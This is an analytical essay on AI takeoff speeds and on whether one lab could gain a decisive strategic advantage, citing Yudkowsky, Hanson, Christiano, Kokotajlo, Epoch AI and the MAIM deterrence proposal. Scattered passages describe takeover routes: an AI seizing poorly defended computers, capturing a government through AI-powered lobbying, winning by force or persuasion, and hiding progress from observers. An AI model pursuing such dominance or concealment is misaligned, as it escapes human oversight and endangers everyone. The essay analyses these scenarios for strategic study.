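Yudkowsky expected the leader to speed up enormously while everyone else stayed roughly where they were. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his prediction of a fast, local rise in capability, taking weeks or hours, that would leave one AI far more intelligent than anything else and able to produce decades' worth of new technology in a short time.

Yudkowsky's main opponent was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in a series of blog posts from November 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools secret and uses them to improve one another until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computer tools could help people build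 better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team broke up.

Hanson thought Engelbart had not taken over the world because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this also explained why human brains had taken over the world.

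Engelbart's tools still needed engineers to use them, so his failure is weak evidence about an AI that replaces the engineers. Such an AI might also produce many of the small insights itself. In 2026, AI agents were already good at finding modest improvements by trying hundreds of changes, but they could not replace the experience of outside users.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued for gradual change in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one and usually has almost as large an effect, so somebody will probably build an AI that improves itself slowly before anyone builds one that does so very quickly. The leader's rivals would have the slower systems too, so they would already be progressing faster than normal when the leader automated its research.

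*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent takes about 23 years to double. Everybody would notice such growth, and governments would have years to react.

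Christiano acknowledged that no useful weaker version of nuclear weapons had preceded them. He thought the best argument against him was that humans had far surpassed chimpanzees, even though the two species are closely related. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Events up to 2026 fit his view better than Yudkowsky's, because AI was speeding up research at more than one company before any of them had automated it, though this doesn't rule out a later jump by a single company.

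Ben Hoffman pointed out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement can give an AI a growing lead only if it is the AI's fastest way to progress. If the AI could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needed, its progress would depend on the wider economy, as its rivals' progress would.

In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence rises with *S*^α × *H*^β, where *S* is software that it must write for itself and *H* is hardware that it can buy. The exponents α and β measure how much each one helps. The AI improves fastest if the share of its effort that goes into software is

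α / (α + β).

If software and hardware help equally, the AI should spend half its effort on its own algorithms and half on earning money for chips. This split stays the same if chips become cheaper or the AI's work becomes more valuable. But if outside investors pay for the chips and supply half of the project's total resources, the AI can put all its own effort into its algorithms. The AI companies of 2026, which relied heavily on investors, were therefore closer to Yudkowsky's picture than a self-financing AI would be. The result also depends on companies keeping their algorithms secret. If they licensed them to one another, anyone with enough money could assemble a leading AI, and a single winner would be unlikely.

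### Could gradual progress still produce a winner?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could dominate even if Christiano was right about gradual change. He assumed that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance that a single project could then gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

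Kokotajlo began with military history, noting that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the introduction of iron-hulled steamships. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. So a lead of about 30 years would have been enough for world domination, but nobody ever had one. He reasoned that if technology moved 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years would be enough, and if it moved 100 times as fast, slightly less than four months would be enough.

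Kokotajlo argued that a project doesn't need to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined to lead, in reply to the objection that it couldn't. Every project can use the world's published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the leader only needs more secret ideas than any other single project. If more ideas also make research faster, the leader's advantage grows.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks.

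If a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If general progress then makes everyone ten times as fast, the rival discovers 1,000 a year and catches up in less than four months. The leader would need 3,000 secret ideas to keep its three-year lead. A speed-up that everyone shares therefore shortens both the lead a project needs and the lead it has. Kokotajlo's revised estimate is that a project producing only a small part of the world's progress would find keeping a three-year lead almost as hard as a twentieth-century country would have found extending its lead from three years to 30.

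The correction weakens Kokotajlo's case, but he still thought a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company wouldn't have to fight its government, because it might take control of it through AI-powered lobbying and activism. One reader suggested that the ability to dominate might depend on the number of secret ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo accepted that this was possible. In that case, a leader that kept its discoveries secret could still become strong enough to dominate.

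Nobody knows how large a lead is needed to win. One reader proposed an upper limit of half the world's economic output, arguing that an AI controlling more than that could probably win by military force alone. It might need much less if it were good at persuasion or at exploiting divisions among its opponents.

### How long leads have lasted

Published models have not stayed in the lead for long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

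These figures are for individual models, and a company can lead for longer than any one of its models because it can replace its own record-holder. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and its o3-pro replaced its o3. The time a model spends in the lead also doesn't show how far ahead it is, because a competitor might have an equally good model that it hasn't released yet.

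The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress adds about two points. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, a figure they consider too high. Even at that rate, a company whose model was two points better would do research only about 20 per cent faster. Under the formula for leads, a four-month head start would then grow to less than five months. AI in 2026 was not yet good enough at research to turn a small advantage into a large one.

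Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best of them with the best closed models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. On average they trailed by four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month figure is lower partly because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of simulated repetitions of the scoring. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows to six months.

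Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open models trail the leading ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers focus more on the public ones. Leading companies also sometimes keep their best models to themselves. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

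These leads come from a period when people did most of the research and all companies drew on much the same published ideas. Competitors could also hire each other's staff and buy each other's models to help write code, so they largely shared any speed-ups, as in the bottom row of the table. A company with an automated researcher could keep its speed-up to itself. If it moved ten times as fast while everyone else kept the normal pace, a seven-week lead would become 16 months of normal progress, and a seven-month lead would become almost six years.

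But the follower might also catch up sooner than the record suggests. If it knew that a rival had succeeded, it would know which kind of system to build, and it might need only one leaked method to finish.

### How gains leak

A company can lose its advantage by publishing its methods, which makes them available to everyone at once. Researchers who change jobs also take what they remember with them, and a spy or hacker might steal the code or a copy of the finished model.

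Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a better one. They buy access to it, ask it many questions and teach their model to imitate the answers. This transfers some of the better model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. The developer can prevent this by not selling access to its best model, but then it gives up the revenue.

Automation could make some of these leaks rarer, because AI systems that do research don't leave for a better salary, and a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people who know its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common in a faster world, because people and institutions would remain much the same. If a rival steals the leader's secrets once a year, a leader at the normal pace can build up at most 12 months of secret progress between thefts, while a leader moving ten times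 as fast can build up the equivalent of 120 months at the normal pace.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether a leader can keep its technology from rivals. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, but still took four years longer than the United States to build one. Kokotajlo thought an AI project would be easier to protect against leaks than a national economy, though he wasn't confident.

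Stealing a single model file could erase a lead that took years to build. A stolen copy of an automated researcher can immediately start work on its successor, so the thief gains the leader's automated researchers as well as its methods. The theft does more damage if the model can do more of the research. AI would help both the hackers attempting such a theft and the defenders trying to stop it.

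Leaks also affect how fast the whole field moves, because laboratories can amplify one another's gains. Burtsev simulated three ways of organising research. On his scale, 0.5 represents artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 0.8 represents superintelligence. The table shows how long it takes the first laboratory or group of countries to reach each level.

| Scenario | Research effort, compared with the reference case | Development cycle | Time to 0.5 | Time to 0.8 |
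|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 times | About 4 months | 10.4 years | 16.5 years |
| Open exchange of ideas | 0.8 times | 6 months | 9.8 years | 12.6 years |
| Global competition | 1.2 times | 12 months | 9.0 years | 13.4 years |

The open laboratories reach superintelligence four years before the closed ones, with less effort and a longer development cycle. In the closed scenario, the best laboratory begins exactly at the threshold for amplifying its own gains and slowly pulls ahead of the others. Burtsev chose all these values for illustration, so the differences between the scenarios matter more than the dates.

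A laboratory might hope to benefit from others' ideas while hiding its own. In the earlier example, 0.7 of each gain carries over to the next cycle at the same laboratory and 0.4 reaches the other. When both laboratories share, a gain of 1 at each grows to 1.33 after three cycles.

Now suppose that laboratory A stops publishing but can still read B's papers. A's gain rises to 1.1, then falls to 1.05 and 0.93 because B has less and less to publish. B's gain falls to 0.34. A ends up gaining less than it would have by sharing, but almost three times as much as B. In this example, secrecy suits a laboratory that wants to dominate its rival, but not one that wants the best possible AI. Secrecy slows a laboratory much less once automation lets it sustain its own progress.

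### Unequal compute

A rival that learned all of a leader's ideas would still need chips to use them. Hanson's conditions for one competitor pulling far ahead include differences in resources and a tendency for past winners to win again. Yudkowsky added that although many projects can use the same design, an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can keep other AIs from using them.

Suppose two companies start with identical algorithms and automated researchers, but one has four times as many chips. If the extra chips are used only to run more AI researchers, Forethought's median estimate implies that the larger company's software improves about 1.5 times as fast. Its rival then falls behind by about four months of the leader's progress every year. If the chips also allow four times as many experiments and working in parallel loses no efficiency, the larger company could improve its software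 up to four times as fast.

A large stock of chips also lets a company catch up. The first company to automate research may not have the most chips, and a rival with more could overtake it by stealing or rediscovering its methods. A company's lead would be most secure if it had better algorithms and more chips than its competitors, and they couldn't buy either.

### How rivals and governments might respond

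Several followers could pool their discoveries against a leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition might itself gain a decisive advantage. Automation weakens his point about face-to-face work, since AIs doing the research could share their full results immediately. In the example with two laboratories, followers that share everything increase their gains by 10 per cent each cycle, so a secretive leader whose gains hold steady would eventually lose its advantage.

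A leader can also lose time by pausing to make its systems safe. At the normal pace, a two-week training pause like OpenAI's in 2026 loses at most two weeks of progress. A company moving ten times as fast would lose 20 weeks of normal progress in the same two weeks. The delay is still only two weeks on the calendar, so a company with a four-month lead could pause for up to four months to work on safety before a rival drew level. A company with a 12-day lead could hardly pause at all without losing it, unless its rivals paused too.

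Partial restrictions, like those OpenAI put on Astra, slow a company less because its researchers can use the chips for other models. But as AI does more of the research, restricting the company's best model slows that research more.

Governments might step in to stop a foreign project from winning. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives two reasons they would fear that outcome. If AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend largely on how much AI it could run, much as it now depends on labour. AI might also give one country a decisive weapon, such as an advanced drone swarm or a cyberweapon.

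Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking such dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For the threat to work, a rival has to notice the project in time. A rival that is seven months behind has seven months to detect the acceleration, decide that it is real and act. By the end of that time, if the leader has been moving at ten times the normal pace, the rival is 70 months of normal progress behind.

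Hoffman noted that self-improvement could be hard to spot at first because it may need few outside inputs, and Burtsev's model shows that crossing the threshold need not produce a visible jump. Satellites can show a state that a rival has built a new data centre, but not that it is running a better training method on existing chips. Deterrence therefore works better against an acceleration that needs a lot of new hardware than against one driven by software. The threat of sabotage gives every project another reason to hide its progress.

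*AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and others, instead aims to delay superintelligence, according to Lawfare, which interviewed Kokotajlo about it. The plan has the United States and China being extremely open about their AI research to avoid a race. Openness would let each country see how fast the other was moving. In Burtsev's model, though, sharing research also makes everyone faster, so the two countries would have to agree on limits as well as inspections.

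Cunningham and colleagues point out that political and legal constraints could slow AI deployment considerably even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were met. Rules that bind all companies in one country equally may leave the order among them unchanged while helping foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

### Forecasts of date and speed

A simple METR model from early 2026 predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research and development by about 2032. Other forecasts give much later dates, but for broader abilities. Burtsev cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences together gave a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. He also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, on which 205 experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. A quarter of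 the answers were earlier than 2039 and a quarter later than 2065. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical job.

These dates can all be right. AI might automate its own research in 2032 and meet the panel's definition of AGI in 2050. But an 18-year gap would mean that feedback was weak or that research skill was slow to turn into other abilities, and in either case nobody could rely on a lead of a few months.

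A forecast for AGI also reveals little about how much time rivals would have afterwards. In Burtsev's simulations, stronger feedback shortens the wait for AGI, but it shortens the step from AGI to superintelligence far more:

| Strength of feedback | Time to AGI | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 72 years |
| Weak | 21 years | 53 years |
| Just above the threshold for a while | 13 years | 12 years |
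| Strong | 8 years | 2.7 years |
| Very strong | 4.5 years | 5 months |

If going from AGI to superintelligence took 12 years, a rival four months behind would be at little disadvantage. If it took five months, the leader would be most of the way to superintelligence by the time the rival reached AGI.

Forecasts of speed are therefore more useful than forecasts of dates for judging leads, but the speed forecasts measure different things. Yudkowsky's weeks or hours refer to the capability of a single AI. Christiano's four-year doubling refers to the output of the whole world, which could grow slowly while one laboratory's software improved very fast. Forethought's estimate is the easiest to apply to a lead, because it covers overall AI progress at a company that has automated its research. Forethought gives about a 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one, which would turn a four-month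 lead into at least a year of normal progress if rivals had not yet sped up. It gives about a 20 per cent chance of ten years' progress in one, which would turn the same lead into more than three years.
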